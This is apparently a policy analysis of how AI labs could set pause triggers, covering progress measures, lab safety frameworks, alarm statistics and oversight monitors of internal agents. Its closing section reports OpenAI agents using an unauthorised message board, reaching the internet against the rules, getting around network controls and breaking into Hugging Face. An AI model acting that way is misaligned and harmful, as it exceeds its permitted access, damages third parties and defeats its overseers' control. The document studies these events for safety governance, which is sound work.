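The comparison of losses and index scores is decisive evidence against a limit on loss alone. Pachocki had already conceded the main point, though, by listing as a weakness that reasoning greatly increases capability without reducing perplexity. The argument that capping pretraining would be dangerous is much weaker, because it relies on a modest difference in scores between models that may differ in more than size.

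Kaplan's examples also come from 2024 and early 2025, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat and most of its gains came from later training. In 2026 the loss was falling fast, and ignoring it would have meant missing a large change. Kaplan prefers to combine several checks: an index of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, estimates of AI research acceleration, auditors working inside the labs, and a delay before a lab uses a new model to build the next. Loss could reasonably be added, since a lab can measure it during pretraining, before the model has run any code or used any tools.

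### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses a more natural unit, hours of human work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model usually succeeds less often on tasks that take humans longer. The researchers fitted a curve to this decline and defined the model's horizon as the task length at which the curve reaches a 50% success rate.

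METR (2026) explains that the hours in the result measure how long the tasks take a human, and that the model usually finishes much faster. People often mistake the result for how long a model can work alone. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues found horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers.

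The choice of tasks affects the measured pace. When METR updated its task set in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which made the measured pace 22% faster even though the models were the same. A rule based on time horizons would have to require evaluators to re-score older models whenever they change the tasks.

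Test tasks also differ from real jobs. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that most benchmark tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, while people at work deal with colleagues, changing goals and disagreement over whether a job was done well. METR's *Notes* report that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automated tests in one popular benchmark. A 27-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a lab can hand an AI any 27-hour job.

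### When models outgrow the tests

A test can't measure the ability of a model that gets nearly everything right. This problem, called saturation, is worst for the newest and strongest models, the ones a pause would concern. METR's time-horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, a few months later, it was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

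Capability indices have the same weakness because of their formula. When a model's score on a test rises from 50% to 50.5%, its estimated ability rises by 0.02 units, but a rise from 99% to 99.5% adds about 0.7 units, 35 times as much. Near the top of the scale, a few errors in the answer key can therefore look like a large change in ability.

Harder tests solve this for a while, and METR has made some. But to find out how long a 100-hour task takes people, evaluators have to pay more than one skilled person to work on it for two and a half weeks each. At the current pace, they may have to start building the next test before they have finished using the last.

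### The share of research that AI does

Progress inside a lab may speed up before the effect is visible in any finished model. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how much AI contributes to the work of AI research, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute.

For the first of these, Anthropic grades its research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from start to finish after a brief instruction, while humans oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work by August, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than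 90% of the work. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

This measure is close to what people worry about in recursive self-improvement, but it doesn't measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the speed-up under Amdahl's law would be only 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the rest, or lower if people spend much of the saved time checking its work. The grading also depends on judgement. Anthropic sorts its own tasks, other labs have no standard method to copy, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work.

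The oversight figures cover about 30,000 agents working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checks each action before it happens. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another system, which reviews the records afterwards, flagged one or two transcripts per thousand, and about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers. A low blocking rate may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses actions it should block, so it is hard to interpret without separate tests of the monitor.

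Anthropic also calculated that safety work received 6% of the compute it used for AI research between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). For the part of the research that AI drives, the share was about 12%. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and points out that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. But one week is a very small sample, and a large training run that starts or finishes during it could change the share considerably.

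If a rule depended on this division, a lab would have a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety research. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) suggests a definition meant to withstand this. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI, and they ignore activities that use little compute. Their definition would penalise some real safety work, but that seems acceptable if the alternative is a limit that labs can avoid by renaming projects.

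### What staff say about their own productivity

Surveys are the quickest and cheapest measure, but they can conflict with other evidence from the same lab. Anthropic's staff survey of March 2026 suggested a fourfold gain, while its count of code per engineer suggested an eightfold one. Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold figure and standard economic assumptions to calculate that coding agents alone were making individual researchers more than twice as productive. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before.

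These numbers can all be roughly right, because they measure different things. Extra code doesn't always produce useful results, and a researcher with more results may still have to wait for chips to run experiments. Measures closer to the models show a smaller speed-up. A lab that promised to pause when "productivity doubles" would have reached that point long ago if it counted code, but would have fallen just short of it by METR's estimate.

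Overstated reports would be manageable if staff always overstated by the same amount, but the amount can change. Suppose that AI speeds up the work 1.5 times and staff say 2. A year later the true figure is 1.8, and staff, who now judge their own work more accurately, also say 1.8. The survey would show a slowdown even though the work sped up. Staff who know that a high answer could stop their project also have a reason to give a lower one. If the company corrects the answers, outsiders have to trust the correction. METR has tried using records instead of surveys. Amy Deng analysed 5,305 transcripts of METR's own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to find an upper limit on the time it could have saved them.

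### Estimating a change of pace

To say that progress has doubled in speed, an analyst needs two rates and a date that separates them. The usual method is to fit one line to the scores before the date and another to the scores after it, and divide the second slope by the first. Take an invented index with these best scores:

| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 118 | 128 |

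For simplicity, each line runs through its first and last points. With the break at month 18, the score rises 12 points in the first 18 months, or 8 a year, and then 16 points in the next year, so the ratio of the two rates is 2. Suppose the lab also has an unreleased model at month 30 that scores 132.

| Break date | Released models only | With the unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 13.3 / 8 = 1.7 | 16 / 8 = 2.0 |
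| Month 18 | 16 / 8 = 2.0 | 20 / 8 = 2.5 |
| Month 24 | 20 / 9 = 2.2 | 28 / 9 = 3.1 |

The same history gives values from 1.7 to 3.1. A lab that wanted to stay below a limit of 2 could choose month 12 and leave out its unreleased model.

Epoch AI reduced this freedom by fitting the date to the data. Its analysts took the 17 models that had set a new record on the ECI and tried 5,000 possible break dates. The date that left the smallest errors was 8 April 2024, with a ratio of 1.85. To see how far chance could affect the result, they repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data. The 90% interval ran from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the break date. Progress very probably sped up, but the data are consistent with anything from a modest increase to a tripling of the pace.

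The later Epoch AI report compared eight curve shapes and found that separate lines for reasoning models and other models best predicted the three accelerating measures. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the report couldn't settle on one growth rate. It also warned that more frequent releases can look like faster progress, and corrected for this by filling in values between releases.

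Including unreleased models raised the estimate for Anthropic from about 1.7 to METR's 1.9, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. With only public models, a reader could still argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. METR could settle the matter only because it had access to internal data, and it reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

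Including unreleased models can bias the measure. Labs have always had unreleased models, so an analyst who counts today's but leaves out those of two years ago will overestimate the recent pace of progress. Dating every model in both periods from the end of its training would avoid this.

The ratio also depends on the scale. OpenAI's loss fell seven times faster after the break in its trend, while Epoch AI's index rose less than twice as fast after an earlier break. Neither scale measures intelligence in natural units, and stretching the upper part of an index would raise the ratio without any change in the models. "Twice as fast" therefore has a fixed meaning only if a rule specifies the measure, the scale, the baseline period and the models that count.

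No single measure meets all the requirements of a rule for pausing. The measures that give the earliest readings tend to be the least closely tied to danger, and the figures most closely related to recursive self-improvement come from the companies that would lose money if they paused.

| Measure | Speed of reading | Resistance to gaming | Closeness to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training begins | Moderate; a lab can shift work to a helper model | Low, since smaller runs now produce stronger models |
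| Pretraining loss | During pretraining | Low unless labs share a test text and report bits per byte | Moderate; misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Capability index | Once the model is ready for testing | Moderate if outsiders choose the benchmarks, low if the lab does | Moderate; mostly reflects mathematics and programming |
| Time horizon | Slow, and slower as tasks lengthen | Fairly high if an outside evaluator keeps the tasks private | Fairly high for models that act on their own |
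| Share of research done by AI | Monthly, if the lab keeps records | Low; the lab grades its own work | High for recursive self-improvement, but not a speed |
| Staff reports | Within days | Very low | Low; output per person can rise much faster than capabilities |

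## Setting a trigger on the speed of progress

A pace trigger is a rule that obliges a lab to act when progress reaches a certain speed. Besides a measure and a baseline period, its drafters have to specify how large a speed-up counts, how long it has to last and whether AI has to be the cause. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all put some version of a pace trigger into their frontier safety frameworks, but they define these terms so differently that one lab could meet its trigger years before another at the same pace.

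### Anthropic's trigger

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, contains a threshold called "Automated R&D in key domains". Anthropic meets it if its models can replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (defined as within a factor of five). It also meets the threshold if there is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress for reasons probably related to the automation of AI research.

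Progress counts as dramatic acceleration if it meets two conditions. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities". The baseline is the higher of two rates, the one Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest it has seen without them over at least three model generations. Second, it must be plausible that the doubling is "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering" and not to more staff or chips, so that even greater acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

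Doubling the pace of progress means making two normal years' progress in one year, as a footnote explains. If a lab's compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. At double the pace, the gain in a year is 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Anthropic took several attempts to define this trigger. The February 2026 version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this wording could refer to capabilities or to researchers' productivity. In April, the company specified capabilities, as it explained in its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026). That made the trigger harder to meet, since productivity can double long before the pace of progress does.

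The July revision does not count cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be, but other sources of progress slow down and the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic excluded these cases because the trend might continue. A lab that ran short of new chips could therefore come to depend on AI for most of its research without meeting the acceleration condition, and only the condition about replacing its researchers would still apply.

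When the threshold is met, Anthropic must carry out a list of plans, but it does not have to pause. The plans are to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, assess alignment systematically, and search internally for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) more effectively than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic must also report on this work and have at least one outside expert review it. It had finished some of the list before it declared the threshold met in November. The security projects were under way by April, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company reached its jailbreak goal on 6 October.

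The policy requires a delay in only two situations. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past the threshold, it must delay its work as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same argument about their own risks, it must match their precautions, delaying if necessary. In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

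In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written when the policy was new, thezvi objected that nothing in the policy stops a release and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument. He also thought a risk report every three to six months was too slow for a company releasing a model about every two months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, which partly answers the complaint about timing, but the other two objections still stand.

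### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, is like giving each of them a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then meet a higher security standard.

The "Critical" level is for models capable of full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI would recognise it by a superhuman research-scientist agent, or by a generational model improvement "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a step as large as the one from o1 to o3 in four weeks. At this level OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

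This is the strictest obligation that any of the three labs attached to a pace trigger, but the hardest to set off. A lab that kept up a fivefold pace for three months would produce about three generations of models, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before it met the condition. OpenAI calls the fivefold pace a lagging indicator and the research agent a leading one.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 sets a threshold at a model whose use in AI development has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The February 2025 version gave a twofold increase over the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Without a number or a baseline period, the company has much more room to decide that it hasn't crossed the threshold. If it does cross it, the framework calls for stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and for a documented safety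 argument before large-scale internal use, but it doesn't call for a halt to training.

### Proposals from outside the labs

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), which researcher Tom Davidson describes as a rough research note, proposes a more exact rule. It measures software progress, meaning everything that improves AI without more computing power. Davidson thinks the danger begins when AI can drive software progress at three times its 2020–23 pace. If the compute needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every 12 months, it would then halve every four. After a year, training that model would take an eighth of the compute, which Davidson likens to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 with no extra training compute.

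A lab following the rule would act earlier, when progress reaches twice the old pace. The warning comes when the lab makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months or less and AI is plausibly the reason. Davidson chose a long period so that a brief lucky streak would be less likely to trigger the warning. If AI is very probably the cause, a year's progress in six months is enough. Labs would measure their progress every two months.

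A sudden jump could take a lab past three times the old pace before this warning appeared, so Davidson adds a second warning based on what models can do. A lab might give each new model ten AI research tasks and argue that a model that completes fewer than five on its own could not speed up research very much. If either warning appears, the lab should pause unless it already has protective measures, including outside approval of its most important decisions and security that can withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

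The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, prefers a trigger based on a milestone rather than a speed of progress. In its *How to pace the US frontier*, aggressive pacing starts at roughly the "Automated Coder" milestone, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Team members' median forecasts for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030.

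This avoids any argument about baselines, but no company will face that choice, so somebody has to judge what a company would choose. The group worries that more dangerous milestones may have passed by the time people agree on this one. Its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing would already be useful, but they all want to start testing a moderate version now so that governments and auditors learn how to do it.

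*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes two thresholds, drawing on a two-day workshop of 20 experts from several countries. A lab reaches one of them when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers. By then, the lab should thoroughly understand how its systems are trained and tested, and be able to detect agents seriously misusing its computers, such as by starting an unauthorised training run.

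The other threshold is AI that can improve itself, or other AI, to the point of being able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. It must be able to do this within about a year, with less than 100 times the compute that leading developers use for training and with help from only a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. By this stage labs should promptly tell their governments about any new catastrophic risk, and have enough security to stop AI systems or well-funded attackers from stealing their critical software.

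Clymer and colleagues call these thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". They are deadlines for preparation, and the proposal doesn't require labs to stop. The table therefore includes only the proposals that specify a speed of progress.

| Trigger | Measure and baseline | Multiple | Duration | Must AI be the cause? | What the lab must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall capabilities, against progress without significant AI help | 2 | None stated for the doubling | Plausibly, in large part | Carry out planned safeguards; delay only in limited cases |
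| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | Time per model generation, against 2024 | 5 | Several months | Yes | Halt development until it has specified safeguards |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | AI progress, against "historical rates" | None stated | None stated | Yes | Improve security; make a safety argument before wide internal use |
| Forethought, warning level | Software progress, against 2020–23 | 2 | 18 months, or 6 if AI is very probably the cause | Plausibly | Pause unless protective measures are in place |

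### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic and Davidson both chose a factor of two, but Anthropic's trigger can be much harder to meet. In the policy's own example, compute and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain in a normal year. If compute keeps growing at that rate and AI speeds up only the algorithms, they would have to become 27 times as efficient in a year to reach the 81-fold gain that counts as doubling the pace. That is three years of software progress in one, the pace at which Davidson thinks the danger begins.

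In general, if compute accounts for a share c of normal progress and keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to be (2 − c)/(1 − c) times as fast as normal for overall progress to double. That factor is 3 if compute's share is one half, as in the example, and about 2.3 if it is one quarter. A drafter who wants a warning and copies Anthropic's number may therefore set a trigger closer to a danger level.

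The baseline matters just as much. On Epoch AI's capability index, a trigger set at double the pace before April 2024 would go off at 16.6 points a year, only slightly above the 15.5 measured since. A trigger set at double the later pace would go off at 31. Anthropic's baseline excludes periods in which AI contributed significantly to research, so somebody has to decide when those contributions became significant. Choosing a later date could include more AI-assisted progress in the baseline and so raise the trigger. Fixed years, as in Davidson's and OpenAI's rules, are easier for an outsider to check.

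Labs have good reason to ask whether AI is causing a speed-up, because one that comes from extra staff doesn't compound as recursive self-improvement can. But if progress doubles because a lab hired more people, evaluators have just as little time to test each model. Davidson accepts that many of the protective measures may be needed in that case too. He wants labs to pause at least temporarily once they see three years of progress in 18 months, while they work out the cause and whether the pace will last. Pausing first is sensible because attributing progress to AI takes time and judgement, and a lab allowed to keep working until it has an answer has little reason to hurry.

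### Placing the early warning

A trigger set exactly at the dangerous level goes off too late, because safeguards take time to build. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding consequences, but hasn't specified any for automated research. How much earlier depends on the lead time, which has three parts:

lead time = gap between measurements + time to decide + time to build safeguards

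The gap counts in full because a model could pass the warning level the day after a test, and nobody would notice until the next one. If a capability doubles every T months, and L is the lead time in months, the alarm belongs at

alarm level = danger level / 2^(L/T)

A lab that measures every three months, needs one month to decide and needs five to build has an L of nine months. If the doubling time is seven months, the lab should set its alarm at 1/2^(9/7), or about 41%, of the danger level. If the doubling time is 3.6 months, METR's recent estimate for time horizons, the alarm should be at 1/2^(9/3.6), or about 18%.

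Suppose the lab considers a time horizon of 160 hours dangerous, roughly a month of full-time human work. At the old pace of progress, it would have set its trigger at about 66 hours, but it should now set it at about 28. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, just short of the new trigger but far below the old one.

If the alarm stays at 66 hours, models reach 160 hours about 4.6 months after passing it, instead of nine. In the worst case, the lab takes three months to discover that a model has passed the alarm and another month to decide what to do. That leaves less than three weeks for five months of work.

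Anthropic's original policy aimed for a buffer of this kind, a sixfold margin of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) between its tests and the dangerous level. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the footnote to the current policy, a sixfold margin lasts nearly ten months. At double that pace, it lasts five. Anthropic dropped the fixed margin in October 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to say how large the margin should be. It also lengthened one of its testing intervals from three months to six because it found that frequent tests left its staff too little time to improve them. Both concerns were reasonable, but three more months between tests would require setting the alarm 1.8 times lower at today's pace.

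Capability indices need a different formula because they rise by points instead of doubling. The alarm should be below the danger level by a gap equal to the annual rise multiplied by the lead time in years. If an index rises 15.5 points a year, nine months' warning requires a gap of 11.6 points. At twice that pace, it requires 23 points.

Measurement error can also reduce the warning time. METR's time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3, which equals 4.3 months of progress at the new pace. A cautious drafter would therefore divide the 18% by 2.3 and set the alarm at about 8% of the danger level. The doubling time could also shrink further while the lab is preparing. If it fell to 1.8 months for the whole period, nine months' notice would require an alarm at 3%. The formula should therefore use the fastest pace the drafter thinks is plausible.

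Some safeguards take so long that no alarm can come early enough. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare. With a lead time of 24 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alarm has to go off at 1% of the danger level. In the 160-hour example, that's a time horizon of about an hour and a half, which the best models passed in 2025. Labs therefore have to start this work without waiting for a trigger, and use the early warning only for measures they can finish in months.

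### Why a pace alarm sounds late

The triggers discussed so far are based on a level of ability. A trigger based on the speed of progress has an additional delay, because evaluators have to observe progress for some time before they can measure its speed. Davidson's 18-month period shows how much this delay can matter.

If the pace of software progress rises steadily over two years from its old level to the danger level of three times that, it passes double after 12 months. But the average over the previous 18 months doesn't reach double until month 21, when the current pace is already 2.75 times the old one. The lab then gets three months' warning instead of 12, and up to two of those months may pass before its next measurement. If the lab averages over six months instead, as Davidson allows when AI is very probably the cause, the trigger is met in month 15, nine months before the danger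 level.

A sudden change is worse, because if a lab's pace jumps straight to triple, its 18-month total reaches three years' worth of progress only after nine months at that speed. This delay is a strong reason to keep Davidson's test of research tasks alongside the measure of pace.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told prospective investors in November 2026 that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. The words "or expect" in Anthropic's trigger are useful because they let the company act on a forecast before benchmark scores confirm it. However, outsiders can check published scores much more easily than a forecast about models that don't exist yet.

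### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm stops work that was safe to continue. Chips sit idle or do less valuable work, rivals may catch up, and staff take the next alarm less seriously. A missed alarm lets a lab reach a dangerous level without the safeguards it needs. Lowering the threshold reduces missed alarms but causes more false ones, and only better measurement reduces both.

METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic shows how uncertain a single reading can be. Its figure of 1.9 had a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Treating that interval as a rough guide to the probabilities gives about a 40% chance that the true figure was above two. METR also warns that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

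Suppose evaluators take six readings like these a year, each with about as much random error as METR's, and the errors are independent. The table compares a rule triggered by one reading of 2 or more with one that requires two such readings in a row.

| Rule | Chance of a false alarm within a year if the true pace is 1.5 | Chance of no alarm after two readings if the true pace is 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
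| One reading of 2 or more | 19% | 0.6% |
| Two in a row of 2 or more | 0.6% | 15% |

Neither rule suits every purpose. Using the sensitive rule to stop all training would cause an unnecessary stop about once every five years, and more often if the true pace were closer to two. The stricter rule would quite often let a fast-moving lab continue for another two months or longer.

It makes sense to use both, because a review is much less disruptive than a stop. If an unnecessary response does harm F and a missed danger does harm M, a lab should respond once the probability of danger exceeds F/(F + M). If missing the danger is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary stop, the lab should stop at a probability of 10%. If a review does a tenth as much harm as a stop, the lab should start one at about 1%. So a lab should start a review after a single high reading and stop the work if the readings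 stay high. The review can include extra tests and a check on whether AI caused the high reading.

By this formula, METR's single reading would justify an immediate stop if a missed danger really were nine times as harmful as a false alarm, because there were two chances in five that the pace had doubled. Waiting for confirmation is reasonable only if the alarm is set far enough below the danger level to leave time for it. A lab with no such margin should stop work when the review begins.

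### Repeated looks at noisy data

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they check the results of a drug trial while it is still running, so that they can stop early if the drug clearly works or is hurting people. Each extra check raises the odds of mistaking luck for a real effect. In 1969 the statistician Peter Armitage and colleagues calculated that a test with a 5% chance of a false positive at a single check has a 14% chance over five checks and 19% over ten.

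Trial designers respond by fixing the number of checks in advance and requiring stronger evidence at each one than they would for a single check. Under Stuart Pocock's rule (1977), a trial with five checks stops only if the difference between the groups is at least about 2.4 times its standard error, instead of the usual 1.96. Under Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's rule (1979), the threshold starts at about 4.6 standard errors and falls to about 2.0 by the last check. An independent committee usually reviews the results, so that the people running the trial can't stop it when the results suit them.

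While a drug company may hope to find an effect, a lab that wants to continue hopes not to find one. If the true pace is exactly double, each new, independent measurement has about a 50% chance of falling below the threshold, so a lab that measures three more times has about an 88% chance of getting at least one reassuring result. A pace trigger therefore needs a fixed schedule of measurements, and the lab has to count all of them.

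Trials also show that a second reading may confirm very little. The risk over ten checks is 19%, rather than the 40% that ten independent tests would give, because each check reuses the earlier patients' data. With Davidson's method, two readings two months apart share 16 of their 18 months, so the second will nearly always agree with the first. The estimates for Anthropic rose in the autumn of 2026, starting at 1.5 or more by thezvi's account, but they weren't separate confirmations either, since the last increase came partly from counting unreleased models. A fast pace should count as sustained only if it shows up again in models that finished training after the first reading, or in a different kind of measure.

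A lab may have to monitor progress for years while the pace changes, whereas most clinical trials have a planned end and assume that a drug's effect stays about the same. The people who write the lab's criteria should decide how many false alarms a year they can accept. They shouldn't copy the very strict early thresholds of the O'Brien-Fleming method, which would delay a response just when a new acceleration begins. The way trials monitor harm is a better model, because their committees often stop a trial on weaker evidence of harm than of benefit.

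The review also needs a deadline, or a lab could avoid a stop by never finishing it. If the evaluators still can't rule out by then that the fast pace is real, the lab should stop, as it would after a second high reading.

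## Triggers other than speed: dangerous abilities, missing safeguards and incidents

A pause trigger based only on the speed of progress would miss a model that became dangerous while progress continued at its usual pace. It would also miss a lab's failure to monitor its existing models. Drafters can cover these cases with triggers based on a model's abilities, its safeguards, incidents, and whether evaluators can still assess it.

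### Dangerous abilities

Labs built their first frontier safety frameworks around abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, noted that they had given little explanation of how they chose these thresholds. He suggested five criteria for a good tripwire:

- There is a plausible account of how a model with the ability would add to the risks society already faces if its developer released it widely without special protection.
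- Reducing the risk could require difficult safeguards. If cheap and quick ones would do, the developer should adopt them without waiting for a trigger.
- The possible damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. AI-assisted fraud might not qualify, because banks could strengthen their defences after the first cases.
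- The description is precise enough to guide the design of "limit evals", the hardest tests that evaluators could run in practice.
- The ability might appear fairly soon.

His six candidates cover chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion and the automation of AI research.

Limit evals matter because easy tests can only reassure. A model that fails basic questions about biological weapons almost certainly can't coach someone through making one, but a model that answers them all may not be able to either. A limit eval might have novices attempt harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some without. If the model passes even this, Karnofsky argues, the lab should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability, since no practical test remains that could show otherwise. A clause based on this idea could read:

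The ability trigger goes off when a model succeeds in at least half of its attempts at the hardest practical test of a listed ability.

A vaguer threshold makes it easier for a lab to avoid saying whether a model has reached it. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. It also covers one that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company might already have reached this threshold. The agents had certainly exploited unknown flaws, but "all severity levels" and "many" are open to interpretation. OpenAI didn't respond when Platformer asked whether the model qualified (*A big week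 for AI denialism*).

OpenAI handled its next model, Astra, better. In August it took precautions because it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber ability. But Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework that contained the Critical threshold. If a lab revises a threshold just as its models reach it, the lab can easily set the new one higher, so the old threshold should stay in force until someone outside the lab has approved the new one.

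### Missing safeguards

A safeguard trigger applies when a model lacks protection it needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires such protection before release for models at the High capability level, and during development for models at the Critical level, even if the company never plans to release them.

In August 2026 OpenAI applied this idea to individual pieces of work. OpenAI kept many of Astra's training and testing jobs paused until staff had moved them to more secure systems, while others that already met the standard went ahead. This is much less disruptive than stopping everything, and it gives each team a reason to finish its security work. A general version could read:

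> The safeguard trigger goes off when any run of a listed model lacks a required safeguard, or when a required safeguard fails its latest test.

An auditor can easily check the first half with a list of runs and the safeguards active on each. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had systems reading its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. But OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that none of these systems covered the tests in which the attack began, a gap that such a list would have exposed.

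Judging whether a safeguard is good enough is much harder. A commentator complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was very unclear what level of assurance would suffice against misuse. If a lab can choose an easy test for its own safeguards, it can avoid this trigger even when they are poor.

### Should a trigger count safeguards?

A capability-only trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of its safeguards, while a risk trigger depends on the danger that remains once the safeguards are working. OpenAI writes one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and an internal group of safety leaders uses both to judge the remaining risk. Google DeepMind (2025) also explicitly decides whether a risk is acceptable.

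Capability-only triggers are simpler than risk triggers and harder to argue away. But a model doesn't lose an ability because its developer has improved security, so a lab can't use a capability-only trigger to decide when it is safe to continue. It can use a risk trigger for this if its estimate of its safeguards is accurate.

Suppose that one in 50 long runs of a model would end in a serious break-in without safeguards, and that the lab has two safeguards that each stop 90% of attempts. If they fail independently, only 1% of attempts get past both, which means one break-in in 5,000 runs. If both rely on the same vulnerable software, they may fail together and let 10% through, which means one break-in in 500 runs, ten times as many. Shared weaknesses are a real danger. In July, OpenAI's agents got around the company's network controls through a single internal service that supplied software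 packages.

A lab can also misjudge risk by counting safeguards that aren't switched on. After the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in the same test more than 100-fold. Those protections were absent in July, partly because evaluators turn safeguards off to see a model's full abilities. A risk rating based on the public product would have greatly understated the risk during the test.

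The best arrangement is to require a lab to prove that its safeguards work when a model meets a capability trigger, and to let work continue only if the lab succeeds. The lab should get credit only for safeguards that are active during the work in question, and a second safeguard should earn extra credit only if the lab can show that it doesn't share a weakness with the first.

### The Hugging Face attack as an incident trigger

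No test can provide the evidence an incident does, because in an incident something has actually gone wrong. OpenAI's reports show that the company had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet against the rules |
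| 27 June | Staff traced a security alert to a test whose agents were using the message board; the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found an administrator-level break-in at the internal software service and took the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cyber tests after blocking the flaws it knew about |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not notice |
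| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests and then to discover that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility |

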